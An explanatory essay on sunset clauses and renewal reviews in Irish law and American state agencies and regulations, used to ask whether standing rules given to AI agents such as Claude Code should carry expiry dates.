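# Sunset clauses and periodic renewal as models for expiring AI rules

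## How expiry dates work, and what a standing rule for an AI agent is

A sunset clause ends a law, agency, regulation or power on a set date unless someone renews it. Most laws stay in force until a later law repeals them. In *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny*, Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022) trace the British use of sunset clauses to the reign of Henry VII. In *Temporary Legislation*, Gersen (2007) writes that most colonial legislatures in North America had standing committees on the renewal of temporary laws by the mid-1770s. Legislators have since put end dates on tax cuts, antiterrorism powers, pandemic restrictions and whole government agencies.

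The usual case for a date is that rules outlast their reasons. West Virginia University's *There Goes the Sun* offers an extreme example. From 1264 anyone taking a Master of Arts degree at Oxford had to swear never to be reconciled with a man named Henry Symeonis. The university considered dropping the oath in 1651 and kept it without giving a clear justification. It finally abolished the oath in 1827, after 563 years, because nobody understood where it came from. (An archivist worked out in 1912 that Symeonis had murdered a student in 1242.)

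People who use AI agents face a small version of the same problem. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions such as editing files or making payments. Its principal is the person or organisation whose instructions it follows. Principals often give standing rules, which are instructions meant to govern future tasks as well as the present one. Most of these rules have no end date. The effects of expiry dates in the places that have used them longest partly determine whether standing rules should have them too, and how renewal should work.

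### The four parts of an expiring rule

In August 1998 the Real IRA, a dissident republican group, killed 29 people with a bomb in Omagh, Northern Ireland. The Irish parliament, the Oireachtas, responded with new criminal-law powers and put an end date on most of them. Section 18 of the *Offences Against the State (Amendment) Act, 1998* contains the whole expiry mechanism.

Thirteen sections of the Act were to stop operating on 30 June 2000 unless parliament renewed them. Each renewal would set the next expiry date, and the original text let parliament choose any period. A year after passing the Act, parliament capped each renewal at twelve months through the *Criminal Justice Act, 1999*, which made the deadline annual.

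A sunset clause also has a default, which is what happens if nobody acts. Here the thirteen sections lapse. Some sunset clauses don't specify what law applies after a lapse, but subsection 4 does. Any older statute that the lapsed sections had amended returns to the form it had before the 1998 Act, except for changes that other Acts have made in the meantime.

The third part is the review before the expiry date. The justice minister must report to each House on how each section has operated since the last report, up to a date at least 21 days before the motion. Section 18 does not require an outside reviewer or set a minimum time for members to read the report, and the minister who writes it belongs to the government that wants the renewal.

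The last step is the renewal decision, which legislatures often call reauthorization. Both Houses must pass a resolution before the expiry date. The minister moved the first resolution on 20 June 2000, ten days before the powers would have ended, and asked for twelve months (Oireachtas record, 2000). Section 18 treats each section separately, so parliament could keep some and drop others, but in practice one motion covers them all. Renewing many rules by one decision is called bulk renewal.

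A specific sunset provision, as West Virginia University's article uses the term, is an expiry date written into a single statute. A general sunset law puts many bodies on a review schedule, as Texas does with its state agencies. Both have the same four parts.

### Who has to act for the rule to end

A review clause requires someone to examine a rule by a set date, but the rule stays in force whatever the reviewers find, even if the review never starts. Molloy and colleagues note that Canadian statutes fairly often contain one. They distinguish it from a monitoring clause, which has officials collect data on a law as it operates, and from an evaluation clause, which calls for a judgement of the whole act against its aims. Drafters commonly attach one or more of these to a sunset clause, as the Irish parliament did. Ordinary repeal requires no clause, but somebody who wants the law gone must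 write a bill and find a majority for it.

A law with a sunset clause ends unless its supporters act to save it, so its opponents can wait. Without a sunset clause, the opponents must act to end the law. A review clause does not change that, though it may give them better arguments.

Gersen argues that temporary and permanent laws differ only in what happens if the legislature does nothing. For example, one permanent statute that raises military spending by 10 per cent a year produces the same spending as a series of one-year statutes that each raise it by 10 per cent. If passing laws took no effort, the choice between the two forms wouldn't matter, since any majority could repeal or re-enact a law at will. But passing laws takes effort, and in the United States several actors can each block a bill. In the First Congress, during the debate over an end date for a tariff law, Elbridge Gerry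 pointed out that without one, the president or a single chamber could prevent repeal. With an end date, a single chamber can instead let a law die by declining to renew it. The federal ban on certain assault weapons, passed in 1994 with a ten-year limit, expired without a repeal vote because a bill to make it permanent did not pass.

### Real reconsideration and routine renewal

Shifting the burden of action is supposed to make people think again. Alexander Hamilton made this argument in *Federalist 26*, defending the constitutional rule that Congress may fund an army for no more than two years at a time. He argued that legislators would have to deliberate on the need for an army at least once every two years and vote on it in front of their constituents. Gersen, who discusses the passage, is less sure, because a temporary law may be easier to pass in the first place and the renewal debate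 may be less thorough than the original one.

A rule can be renewed after real reconsideration or as a matter of routine. Real reconsideration is an inquiry, held when the rule is due to expire, that could end, change or keep the rule, and whose findings affect which of these happens. A renewal is routine if it happens without an inquiry that could have changed the outcome. The two kinds of renewal look the same to an outsider, because in both a motion passes and the rule continues.

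Four observations help to tell them apart. The first, and the easiest to collect, is the share of expiring rules that end. The second is the share renewed with changes, such as narrower powers or new safeguards, which takes more work because someone has to compare the texts. The third is the quality of the inquiry, which depends on who conducted it, what evidence they had, and whether the people voting had time to read the result. The fourth is whether the findings changed any votes, which is the hardest to establish.

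The share ended can be badly misleading on its own because it doesn't show whether anyone reviewed the laws. Imagine two parliaments that each have a hundred laws expiring and each lose five. One examined all hundred and found ninety-five worth keeping. The other examined none and lost five because nobody remembered to propose renewing them. If the second parliament still wanted those five laws, their expiries were wrongful lapses, yet both parliaments have the same share ended. Legislators also tend to put expiry dates on the measures they trust least, so a high share ended may reflect which laws got a date more than what the date did. Molloy and colleagues quote John Finn, a scholar who studied antiterrorism sunsets in several countries, as saying that success "should not reduce to counting" repeals. Finn judges a sunset clause by whether it leads to better information and better deliberation.

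Very few of the Irish powers have ended. The first renewal motion listed thirteen sections and the 2025 motion listed twelve. Section 5 dropped off the list at some point in between, but the counts don't show whether it lapsed or was repealed by other legislation.

The inquiry is limited. In both 2024 and 2025, parliament received the minister's report a week before the debate. As the minister described it in the Oireachtas debate of June 2024, that year's report contained usage figures from the police commissioner, a brief assessment of the security situation and the commissioner's view that the Act remained an important tool. The police had an obvious interest in the outcome, but their evidence belonged in the report because they knew most about how the powers worked. The weakness is that the report included so little other evidence.

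The Dáil, the lower house, renewed the powers in 2021 by 87 votes to 7, with 5 abstentions, according to the Oireachtas record for 2021. Unease had grown a year later, but the powers were renewed again by 90 to 7, with 31 abstentions, according to the Oireachtas record for 2022. In the Oireachtas debate of June 2023, one deputy moved to leave section 14 out of the renewal and complained that the House lacked adequate information. The amendment must have failed, because section 14 was still on the renewal list two years later.

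The 2025 renewal is the most instructive. In the Oireachtas debate of June 2025, the minister told the Dáil that the authorities had not used seven of the twelve provisions in the past year, and asked for all twelve to continue. RTÉ's *Offences Against the State Act renewed without vote* reported that the motion passed in an almost empty chamber, while the main opposition spokesman was briefly out of the room. An independent review group had already recommended repeal, together with the creation of a standing non-jury court. The minister accepted this in principle but warned that the new system might not be ready within a year. The motion came back in June 2026, and Gogarty (2026), a deputy who supported it, called the annual renewal a "sticking plaster" in *Dáil contributions January to June 2026*.

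The minister argued for keeping the unused sections because a year without use does not make a power redundant. That is fair, but the same report contained usage figures for every year since the Act began, which could have helped distinguish a power that was idle for one year from a power that nobody ever needs. Compiling those figures is a benefit of the annual expiry date. But without some sign that they influenced the decision, the 2025 renewal looks routine.

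### Where AI agents keep standing rules

An agent built on a language model usually starts each session without any of the previous conversation. *Repository memory*, a set of UT Austin course slides, gives a programming example. On Monday a user spends forty minutes explaining to an agent why a certain line of code fails on Windows. On Wednesday, in a new session, the agent writes the same line again. For a correction to last, someone has to put it where the agent will read it in the next session, and there are four common places.

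The best-known form of standing rule is the instruction file, a text file that the agent reads at the start of each session. Claude Code, the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, reads a file named CLAUDE.md; other coding agents use AGENTS.md. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* says that separate files can hold rules for a whole organisation, one user or one project, and that the software joins them instead of letting one override another. The model receives these rules as text to take into account, but nothing forces it to comply, and where two rules conflict it may pick one arbitrarily.

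Stored memories are notes that the agent writes for itself, based on the user's corrections and preferences. Claude Code does this by default and loads the first 200 lines of notes, or 25 kilobytes, into every session. A principal can therefore have standing rules that the agent worded.

Saved permissions are firmer because they are settings that the surrounding software enforces regardless of the model's output, for example by blocking a command. They can also approve actions in advance. According to Claude Almanac's *Scheduled Tasks*, an unofficial guide, answering "always allow" during a scheduled task approves that tool for the task's future runs until the user revokes the approval.

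The fourth place is the recurring task, an instruction that the agent runs at intervals, such as checking new invoices each morning.

Most instructions in these places stay in force until someone removes them. Anthropic advises users to review their instruction files periodically and remove anything outdated or conflicting. This is weaker than a review clause because it sets no date and obliges no one to act. Such files also tend to grow, which makes the advice harder to follow. A stale rule is a standing rule that remains in force after the facts or wishes behind it have changed. In an example from the UT Austin slides, a file includes an instruction for agents to use a workaround, a programmer fixes the underlying fault, and the instruction stays in the file.

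One clear exception is recurring tasks that a user sets up inside a Claude Code session, which expire seven days after creation. Anthropic says this limits how long a forgotten loop can run. The limit is a small sunset clause, with a date and a default (the task runs one last time and deletes itself) but no review. The user can renew a task by cancelling it and creating it again before the week ends. Users who want longer-lived tasks can use the cloud and desktop versions, which Anthropic says persist across restarts. The UT Austin slides suggest that a rule can also end with an event instead of on a date. Notes that hand over unfinished work, for example, should be deleted when the task is done.

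### The office assistant and its four rules

Suppose the manager of a small office uses an AI agent to handle bills, supplies and travel, and has given it four standing rules.

- "Ask me before paying any invoice over $500." This is a restriction, which limits what the agent may do alone.
- "You may reorder printer supplies without asking." This is a permission, and it lets the agent act where it would otherwise have to check.
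- "Book only refundable fares." This is a preference, a choice among options that would all get the traveller there.
- "Invoices are kept in the 2025 folder." This is a description. It has the form of a fact, but it works as an instruction because the agent will look for invoices there and file new ones there.

All four rules could be in one instruction file, or they could be stored in different places. The manager might have saved the printer permission by clicking "always allow", and the agent might have noted the fare preference itself after the manager corrected a booking. If the payment software offers an enforced setting, the manager could put the $500 limit there, and it would apply regardless of what the model decided.

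This manager wrote the rules and can end any of them alone, while the Irish powers need a minister, a report and a majority in each House of the Oireachtas. The contrast is weaker in larger organisations. Claude Code lets a company install a central instruction file that individual users cannot exclude, and a team may share a project file that several people have edited. The Irish motion covers twelve provisions, all of them serious, whereas an instruction file near Anthropic's recommended ceiling of 200 lines could hold well over a hundred rules, most of them trivial.

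An agent's rules are also easy to change. Deleting a line takes seconds, whereas Gersen's explanation of why the default matters so much in a legislature rests on how hard it is to legislate. Gersen also gives a good deal of weight to concentrated interests, which lobby over temporary laws and give legislators a chance to extract favours at renewal. The office manager faces no such lobbying over the rule about refundable fares.

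## State agencies that end unless the legislature continues them

American states have applied expiry dates on a much larger scale than the Irish parliament, mostly to the boards and agencies that license occupations, regulate businesses and run public programmes. Colorado passed the first general sunset law for state agencies in 1976. Alabama, Florida and Louisiana followed within the year, and nineteen more states in 1977. Daniels's *Termination, Innovation and the American States* counts 36 states with such laws by the end of 1981.

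Most of these states followed a model bill from Common Cause, a citizens' lobbying group. In 1976 its founding chairman, John Gardner, presented ten principles for a workable sunset law to a US Senate subcommittee. *The Status of Sunset in the States* (Stephens, 1982) reprints them with Common Cause's own survey of how the laws were working.

Gardner wanted each agency to end on a set date, every six or eight years or so, unless the legislature recreated it by law. States would begin with the programmes best suited to the method and extend it gradually. Agencies in the same policy area would come up for renewal together, so that legislators could merge them or cut them back.

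Most of the other principles concern the inquiry. Existing evaluation staff, given more resources, should write competent studies and get them to legislators before they deliberate. The law should set general criteria for reviewers, and the public should have access to the information and a chance to speak at hearings. Committee members should rotate. Gardner also asked for safeguards against arbitrary termination, including arrangements for an agency's outstanding obligations and displaced staff. These safeguards would make a wrongful lapse less likely and less damaging.

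Of the 35 states that answered the 1982 survey, ten reviewed only regulatory agencies, fifteen also reviewed some others, and ten reviewed every agency the legislature had created. Most began with regulatory boards because these were small enough to practise on. This limited the savings, since many boards are funded by licence fees and abolishing them saves the state little money.

### A Texas review from start to finish

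Texas passed its sunset law in 1977. It gives each agency an end date, usually twelve years after the last renewal. According to the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025), 134 entities are on the schedule, and about 22 come up for review every two years, in time for the legislature's regular session. The commission consists of five senators, five representatives and two members of the public, and has its own staff of reviewers.

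A review begins with a self-evaluation report, in which the agency sets out its mission, programmes and performance data and identifies possible problems. For the agencies due in 2027, the commission posted these reports in September 2025.

The commission's staff then make their own assessment, starting with whether the state still needs the agency. The statute lists sixteen questions for every review, such as whether the agency duplicates another's work, whether it handles complaints promptly, and how it oversees any AI systems it uses. Agencies that license occupations face five more, including whether private certification could do the same job. Anyone may comment at this stage, including licence holders who want to criticise their board, and the staff do not pass the comments to the agency or the commissioners.

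The staff publish a report with recommendations, and the commission holds a public hearing on it. The agency responds and members of the public testify. At a second meeting, the commissioners vote on what to recommend to the legislature. They can also direct an agency to change how it is run without a new law.

The recommendations that need legislation go into a bill. Legislators may change or drop them or add their own, and the governor may veto the bill. If no bill becomes law, the agency ends. It may keep operating for up to a year while it winds down, or another agency may take over its functions. A few entities, such as river authorities and agencies created by the state constitution, are reviewed but cannot end this way, so for them the process is only a review clause.

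This inquiry is much stronger than the annual report on the Irish powers because the reviewers do not work for the agency, have more than a year to cover the agencies on the list, and publish their findings before the legislature votes.

### The Texas record and two of its deadlines

The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission has carried out 603 reviews since 1977, according to its *Impact of Sunset Reviews*. The legislature has abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright (7 per cent of reviews) and another 54 while moving or merging their functions (9 per cent). The agency survived in roughly 84 per cent of reviews. Many agencies have been reviewed several times in those 48 years, so the share of agencies eventually abolished is probably higher than 16 per cent.

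The legislature has also enacted 80 per cent of the commission's recommendations since 2001. This rate is better evidence of real reconsideration than the number of abolitions, because it suggests that the findings affect what legislators do. But it gives a minor reporting requirement the same weight as an abolition, and commissioners who sit in the legislature can raise it by leaving out proposals they expect their colleagues to reject.

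The commission credits the process with $1.1 billion in savings and extra revenue, or $17 for every dollar of its own funding since 1985. Some of this rests on forecasts. The commission expects the 2025 changes to save a net $135 million over five years. Its staff attribute more than $147 million in savings to one change, a requirement that prisons place inmates in rehabilitation programmes faster, and without that forecast the 2025 total would be negative.

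One of the agencies due in 2025 was the Texas Lottery Commission. The reviewers had found that its members were passive in critical functions and that the agency lacked a clear vision for its future. The legislature declined to pass a bill continuing the agency, so it lapsed. A separate law, Senate Bill 3070, moved the lottery and charitable bingo to the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation. The law also adopted many of the reviewers' recommendations and ordered another review of the lottery in 2028–29.

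A lapse can therefore end one arrangement while the underlying work continues. If the office assistant's permission to reorder printer supplies lapsed, the office would still need toner, but the assistant would have to ask before buying it.

The Texas Medical Board, which licenses doctors, faced its deadline in 2017, and the legislature ended its regular session without passing a bill to continue it. Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, who presides over the Senate, had held back a renewal bill to press for a special session on unrelated measures, including one on which public bathrooms transgender people could use. Governor Greg Abbott called the session, and the legislature used it to give the board a short extension. The dispute had little to do with how well the board was working. The deadline was useful as leverage because hardly anyone wanted the state to stop licensing doctors.

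### Whether the gains came first and then faded

By early 1982 the states had reviewed nearly 1,500 agencies. Of the roughly 1,130 whose outcomes Stephens knew, legislatures had ended 18 per cent, modified 38 per cent and continued 44 per cent without change. Daniels cites the same survey for a figure of 271 terminations, but 18 per cent of 1,130 is just over 200, which agrees with Stephens's own total of "more than 200". The higher figure probably comes from applying the 18 per cent to all the agencies reviewed, including those with unknown outcomes.

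Arkansas distorts these shares because it continued a very large number of agencies unchanged in 1979 and 1981. Excluding those agencies, the states ended 21 per cent, modified 44 per cent and left 35 per cent unchanged.

Some of the agencies that ended had already stopped functioning. In 1980 Mississippi scheduled sixteen for review and found that only one was functioning. Abolishing such agencies is useful, but it took no difficult decision. When too many deadlines fall at once, legislatures can also give each agency little thought. In 1977 Alabama's House of Representatives voted on more than 200 agencies in three hours, and it did the same a year later.

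Florida made better use of its early deadlines. Between 1978 and 1980, its legislature reviewed 62 regulatory statutes, abolished 13, substantially changed 37 and made minor changes to the other 12. The reviews led the legislature to deregulate trucking and bus transport within the state, despite heavy lobbying by trucking companies.

The evidence for an early burst of terminations followed by a decline is mixed. The share of reviewed agencies that ended fell from 25 per cent in 1977 to 17 per cent in 1981. But when Stephens excluded Arkansas, outcomes differed little from year to year, apart from a rise in unchanged renewals in 1980.

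The decline is clearer over the following years. Richard Kearney, a political scientist whose 1990 survey Daniels summarises, counted about 325 terminations by January 1989. If just over 200 had happened by early 1982, the pace fell from about 40 a year to about 17. The drop is steeper if the 1982 count was 271. Part of the drop reflects states leaving the sunset process, and the counts don't show how many reviews took place after 1982, so the chance that a given review ended an agency may have fallen less.

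A later sample, in *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015), covers 505 reviews from eleven states, most of them from 2005 to 2014. In 104 of them, or 21 per cent, the board or law ended. Ohio accounts for most of these because it reviews many small boards and temporary committees. Without Ohio the share is about 11 per cent. Alaska, Arizona, Connecticut and Delaware ended none of the 48 bodies they reviewed.

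Texas doesn't fit the pattern. Baugus and Bose count 14 terminations in 79 Texas reviews from 2006 to 2013, or 18 per cent. That is slightly above the state's rate since 1977, even if agencies that were abolished but had their functions transferred count as terminations. A sunset process can evidently keep ending agencies after its first cycle. Texas pays for a permanent professional staff, which may be part of the reason.

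Where the number of terminations did fall, reviewers may have removed the worst agencies first and left those that deserved to survive. Or agencies may have learned how to get through a review, and legislators may have stopped expecting much from it. Termination counts can't show which explanation is right, and they don't measure the size of government either. According to Kearney, Florida ended 90 agencies under its sunset law but also created 104 new ones.

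### Why states gave up

By 1990, twelve of the 36 states with sunset laws had repealed or suspended them. Kearney found that all of these states except Illinois had legislatures poorly equipped for intensive reviews, with part-time members and few professional staff. Some of the twelve had still ended a fair number of agencies, including 28 in Arkansas and 50 in Illinois.

The states that most needed help with oversight seem to have been among the most eager to adopt sunset laws. Daniels compared the order in which states adopted these laws with how quickly they generally adopted new policies, and found that states that were usually slow had acted early. This was probably because weak legislatures saw the laws as a way to gain some control over the executive. Many then found that the laws created work but didn't provide staff to do it.

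In North Carolina, opposition also came from the people under review. In 1981 the state's sunset commission was examining the boards that oversee lawyers and doctors, and both professions objected strongly to its recommendations. The legislature took away the commission's staff and repealed automatic termination. It still required committees to review certain boards, so the law became a review clause rather than a sunset clause.

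Colorado and Maryland came under similar pressure and amended their laws. Colorado lengthened its cycle from six years to ten in 1981, and Florida did the same. The original six to eight years had proved too short for reviews of this depth.

Colorado still uses its sunset process, which the Colorado Office of Legislative Legal Services describes in *The Sunset Process* (2026). Elsewhere, states kept retreating from sunset review after Kearney's survey. Sullivan (2026), in *Sunset Review Process*, a briefing for Montana officials, counts six repeals in the 1990s and notes that many more states turned away from formal reviews. Montana is now considering a return to them. The Montana Department of Labor & Industry's *Sunset Review Policy Recommendation* proposes reviewing every licensing board and licence type at least once in ten years, with related ones in the same cycle. Gardner asked for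 something similar in 1976, but on a shorter schedule.

### What a review costs and who turns up

The 1982 survey gives the most detailed figures on the work each review required. The median review cost $10,000, and the average was nearly $12,000 after Stephens excluded one very high and one very low figure. The median review took 500 staff hours and the average 750. Three states spent fewer than 100 hours on each review and four spent more than 1,000. Planning began an average of eighteen months before the termination date, and the final report was due nine months before it.

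About half the states told Common Cause that legislators found the reviews too time-consuming, and about half lacked good measures of what an agency achieved. Two-thirds still named greater efficiency and accountability as a main benefit. Most of these answers came from officials who ran the reviews, and Common Cause had lobbied for the laws, so the favourable opinions deserve less weight than the costs and counts.

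States that spent more staff time on each review ended a larger share of agencies. This correlation doesn't prove that longer reviews led to more terminations, since reviewers may have spent longer on agencies that were already in trouble. But it is some evidence that the outcome depends on how serious the inquiry is, and not only on the expiry date.

Tennessee handled the burden by spending more time on some agencies than others. Its auditors first surveyed each agency's size, earlier audits, interest from legislators and the likely benefit of a review. They then gave the Department of Mental Health and Mental Retardation 6,000 hours and four agricultural boards fewer than 50. By the same logic, the office manager would think harder about the $500 invoice limit than about the printer supplies.

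The public rarely took part. In 70 per cent of the states, the average hearing drew 25 people or fewer. Representatives of the regulated industries were the largest group, followed by licence holders and the press, then consumer groups. A third of respondents complained that only licensed professionals spoke up. Stephens estimated that legislatures accepted about 69 per cent of reviewers' recommendations. Respondents said the main reason for rejecting the rest was pressure from professional associations.

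A deadline can affect agencies before anyone votes. In the survey, a third of the states had seen agencies improve their procedures ahead of a review. A count of terminations leaves out this benefit, though the survey doesn't record how large or lasting the improvements were.

### Licences that exist and licences that don't yet

Licensing is a good test of whether reviewers can get rid of a rule that organised groups defend. A licence requirement makes it illegal to do a job without the state's permission, which may protect the public but also protects existing practitioners from competition.

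Few states have ever stopped licensing an occupation. Thornton and Timmons (2015), in *The de-licensing of occupations in the United States*, searched legislative audits and other records covering forty years and found eight cases. Courts ended the licensing of private investigators in Colorado and interior designers in Alabama. Virginia stopped licensing naturopaths when it had only four. Thornton and Timmons tie just two of the removals to sunset reviews, both in Colorado, which stopped licensing funeral directors in 1981 and later egg candlers, who hold eggs up to a light to check their quality. In four of the eight cases, attempts to restore the licence soon followed. Alabama stopped licensing barbers in 1983 and passed a law to license them again in 2013.

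The list is incomplete. Stephens reports that Florida's first review cycle ended the regulation of yacht brokers, shorthand reporters, sanitarians and watchmakers. The list includes watchmakers in Minnesota and Wisconsin but none of the Florida removals. More recently, the Texas process eliminated 68 types of licence, registration and permit in the two sessions before 2025, including those for cemetery brokers and guard dog trainers, according to the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission. Removal is therefore less rare than the figure of eight suggests, but it is still unusual in a system that covers nearly 30 per cent of American workers.

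Thornton and Timmons found that reviewers seldom recommend ending a licence, and that legislatures usually keep the licence even when reviewers do. Hawaii's auditor advised the state at least three times to deregulate barbers and beauty workers, and the legislature voted each time to continue licensing them. Maryland's reviewers recommended ending the licensing of foresters in 1982, 1992 and 2012, also without success.

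Reviews held before a licence exists have very different results from sunset reviews. Some states require a "sunrise" review when a group asks the legislature to regulate an occupation. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that brings cases against licensing rules, analysed 494 such reviews conducted in 15 states between 1985 and 2017. About 80 per cent did not recommend a licence. In Colorado and Hawaii, reviewers recommended one less than a tenth of the time.

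Legislatures mostly followed this advice. Of 273 licences that reviewers had not recommended, legislatures declined to create 189. They created the other 84, often years after the review.

Professional associations lobbied in both settings and started at least 83 per cent of the sunrise reviews, so lobbying alone does not explain the contrast. Thornton and Timmons cite the economist William White, who described a ratchet effect. A new licensing law usually exempts people already in the job, so the number of workers falls slowly and wages rise slowly. Removing the law lets in competitors at once, and wages can fall immediately. Incumbents therefore have more reason to fight over removal than over creation, because the immediate loss is larger than the immediate gain. Many boards also bring in at least as much in fees as they cost, so a legislature saves nothing by closing them.

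Some of the contrast probably arises because the two kinds of review consider different licences. A legislature has already approved every existing licence, while sunrise reviewers also see weak proposals, and some groups ask for a licence as many as five times in the same state. Reviewers could apply the same standard to both and still reject more of the new ones. But that can't explain Hawaii and Maryland, where the reviewers wanted to end the licence and the legislature kept it.

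An expiry date helped those reviewers less than it should have. The licence would end if the legislature did nothing, but the incumbents could count on a renewal bill. Making expiry the default works best against rules that nobody is willing to defend. If people will come to depend on a rule, it is better to question it before it is adopted.

### The claim that sunset laws made states richer

Earlier research found little sign that sunset reviews improve state budgets or incomes, where the benefits of removing wasteful agencies and needless restrictions might appear. Baugus and Bose describe a comparison in which states with sunset laws spent slightly less than other states, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

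In 2025 Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt published a much more favourable result in the *Journal of Regulatory Economics*. They used annual data on the states from the early 1960s to the early 2020s and distinguished expiry dates for agencies from those for regulations. Quandt is chief economist at the Cicero Institute, which campaigns for changes in state policy, and Jones is at the company Vulcan Technologies.

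The main method, difference-in-differences, compares how incomes changed in states that adopted a sunset law with how they changed over the same years in states that had not. The gap between the two changes is the estimated effect. This is valid only if incomes in the two groups would have followed parallel paths without the law, after adjusting for measured differences between the groups. The second method, synthetic control, compares one adopting state with a weighted mix of other states that matched its income path before the law. The estimated effect is how far the state's incomes later diverged from those of the mix.

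Quandt's summary for the Archbridge Institute gives an average gain of about 27 per cent of real GDP per person, or roughly $9,000, within ten years of adoption. Other accounts of the same research give higher figures. The Cicero Institute's *New Research* gives 27 to 60 per cent for laws that cover agencies. *An Iridescent Sunset* (Quandt and Jones, 2026), the public deposit of the data and code, gives 59.8 per cent, or $14,000.

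Even the lowest of these figures is hard to believe. A 27 per cent gain over ten years means about 2.4 percentage points of extra growth every year, which would roughly double the usual American rate. In a state of four million people, $9,000 per person comes to $36 billion a year, whereas the largest saving any state reported to Common Cause was Tennessee's $4.5 million in total. Budget savings leave out benefits such as lower prices, and inflation explains some of the gap, but closing boards for watchmakers and yacht brokers could not plausibly explain the rest.

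Other differences between the states are a more likely source. Twenty-three states passed their laws in 1976 and 1977, when energy prices were high. On Daniels's list, the adopters include the oil and gas states of Alaska, Louisiana, Oklahoma, Texas and Wyoming, while the fourteen states without a law include Michigan, New York and Ohio, whose older industries were struggling. Unless the adjustments fully removed such differences, the estimated effect of sunset laws could reflect an energy boom instead.

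Quandt's own checks also cast doubt on the estimated gain of 27 per cent. When the researchers left out states without a good match, the average effect became "meaningfully smaller". Some groups of adopters showed little gain or even a loss, and the evidence was strongest over short and medium periods. A real gain of that size should hold up better when the comparison improves. The research gives some reason to look for an economic benefit, but no reliable estimate of its size.

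Jones and Quandt interpret the pattern as a one-time clear-out. Early reviews remove or reorganise low-value agencies and incomes rise, leaving less for later reviews to improve, so the gains taper off after about five years. This interpretation doesn't depend on the 27 per cent figure, and it fits the slower pace of terminations after 1982 and the states that lost interest, although Texas shows that the decline isn't inevitable. Quandt recommends staggered, intensive reviews to recreate the pressure of the first cycle, and expiry dates on regulations as well as on the agencies that write them. Tennessee has both, and it is the only state where the synthetic-control estimate held up, at about $3,000 per person.

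## Regulations that expire unless they are reviewed or readopted

Tennessee's other expiry dates apply to regulations, the detailed rules that agencies write under powers granted by a legislature. Eleven states had end dates on most of their regulations in September 2020, and two more had dates that applied only in certain circumstances, according to Ballotpedia's *Agency dynamics* (2020). There are far too many regulations for a legislature to review them the way Texas reviews agencies.

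Haskins (2014), in *Legislative Oversight of State Agency Rule-making*, reported that Colorado's agencies adopt more than 500 sets of rules a year, totaling at least 16,000 pages with supporting material. The median agency review in Stephens's survey took 500 staff hours. If reviewing each set of rules took that long, Colorado would need 250,000 hours a year, or about 140 people working full time. The legislative office that checks the rules has about thirty lawyers, who also draft bills.

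The reviewers' time is therefore the main constraint, and states handle it differently. Colorado's lawyers read every new rule but check only whether it is legal. Utah's legislature renews the state's whole code of rules in one sentence. North Carolina makes agencies review their own rules and spreads the work over years.

### One bill for a whole year's rules

A rule that a Colorado agency adopts or amends between 1 November and the following 31 October expires on the 15 May after that period ends, unless the legislature passes a bill to postpone the date. Without such a bill, a rule lasts between about six and eighteen months. The Colorado General Assembly's *Administrative Rule Review* explains that legislators let a rule expire if the agency lacked the authority to make it or if the rule conflicts with the law.

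When staff lawyers find a problem with a rule, they first try to settle it with the agency. If that fails, they argue against the rule at a public hearing, where the agency and members of the public can respond. A committee of legislators votes on the rule but does not consider whether it is good policy. A single bill then renews every rule the committee has not voted against.

The 2025 act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Administrative Rule Review* (2025), renewed a year's rules from every department except six provisions in four of them. The Colorado Office of Legislative Legal Services' *Explanation of S.B. 25-125* (2025) gives the reasons. One provision limited wildfire-protection grants to primary homes, although the statute covered any house in an area at risk. Three let schools count pupils over eleven days when the law specified a single day. The other two referred to outside documents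 without following the rules for doing so. The agencies contested none of these findings.

If agencies were still producing about 500 sets of rules a year, the act singled out provisions in fewer than 1 per cent of them. This was still a real review, since someone compared each rule with its statute and the findings determined which provisions ended. But it covered only legality and took place before anyone could know much about how the rules worked in practice. The act set no new expiry date for the rules it renewed. Under Colorado law, postponing a rule's expiry also does not count as legislative approval, according to Justia's *2018 Colorado Revised Statutes* (2018).

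Under the Utah Legislature's *Utah Code § 63G-3-502*, every rule in force on 28 February, old or new, expires on 1 May unless the legislature reauthorizes it or federal law explicitly requires it. Because this happens every year, Utah's system is, on paper, one of the strictest anywhere.

Utah Legislature's *Reauthorization of Administrative Rules* (2025) has one operative sentence: "All rules of Utah state agencies are reauthorized." An earlier draft (Utah Legislature, 2024) left out one provision, but the bill passed without that exception. The following year's act (Utah Legislature, 2026) excluded five provisions, all from the state's rules on professional licensing. In *Sunset and Cost Benefit Analysis Reforms in the State Regulatory Process*, a Cicero Institute paper, Nolan (2024) supports expiry dates but objects that Utah's single bill falls short of a comprehensive review. That seems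 right, because nobody could reconsider a whole state code each winter, so the yearly deadline almost guarantees bulk renewal.

Tennessee's test is much more demanding. A new permanent rule expires on 30 June of the year after the agency files it. Before then, a legislative committee holds a public hearing, at which the agency must show "by convincing evidence" that the rule should continue. The statute, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, lists ten factors, such as whether the rule is necessary for public health or safety and whether it unnecessarily harms businesses or individuals. The committee may vote to let the rule expire, or ask the agency to amend or withdraw it. If the legislature ends a rule that had amended an older one, the older version continues.

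Here too, legislators renew the rules in bulk. The Tennessee General Assembly's *Public Chapter No. 332* (2023) continued every permanent rule filed since the start of 2022 and set no new end date. Its *Senate Bill 2132* (2026), as amended in the Senate, continued the rules filed since January 2025 except for three on how charter schools apply to open more schools.

| Renewal bill | Rules up for renewal | Singled out to end |
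|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2025 | One year's new and amended rules | 6 provisions |
| Colorado, 2026 (in committee) | One year's new and amended rules | None |
| Utah, 2025 | Nearly every rule in force | None |
| Utah, 2026 | Nearly every rule in force | 5 provisions |
| Tennessee, 2023 | Permanent rules filed since January 2022 | None |
| Tennessee, 2026 (as amended in the Senate) | Permanent rules filed since January 2025 | 3 rules |

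These six bills singled out fourteen items in total. The figure understates the effect of the deadlines, because agencies sometimes fix or withdraw a rule before the bill reaches a vote. An agency that expects a hostile hearing may also write a milder rule, or none. Even so, the bills reverse the legal default that each rule expires unless legislators save it, because they save every rule that nobody has objected to. An opponent of a rule must therefore do almost as much work as if the rule had no expiry date.

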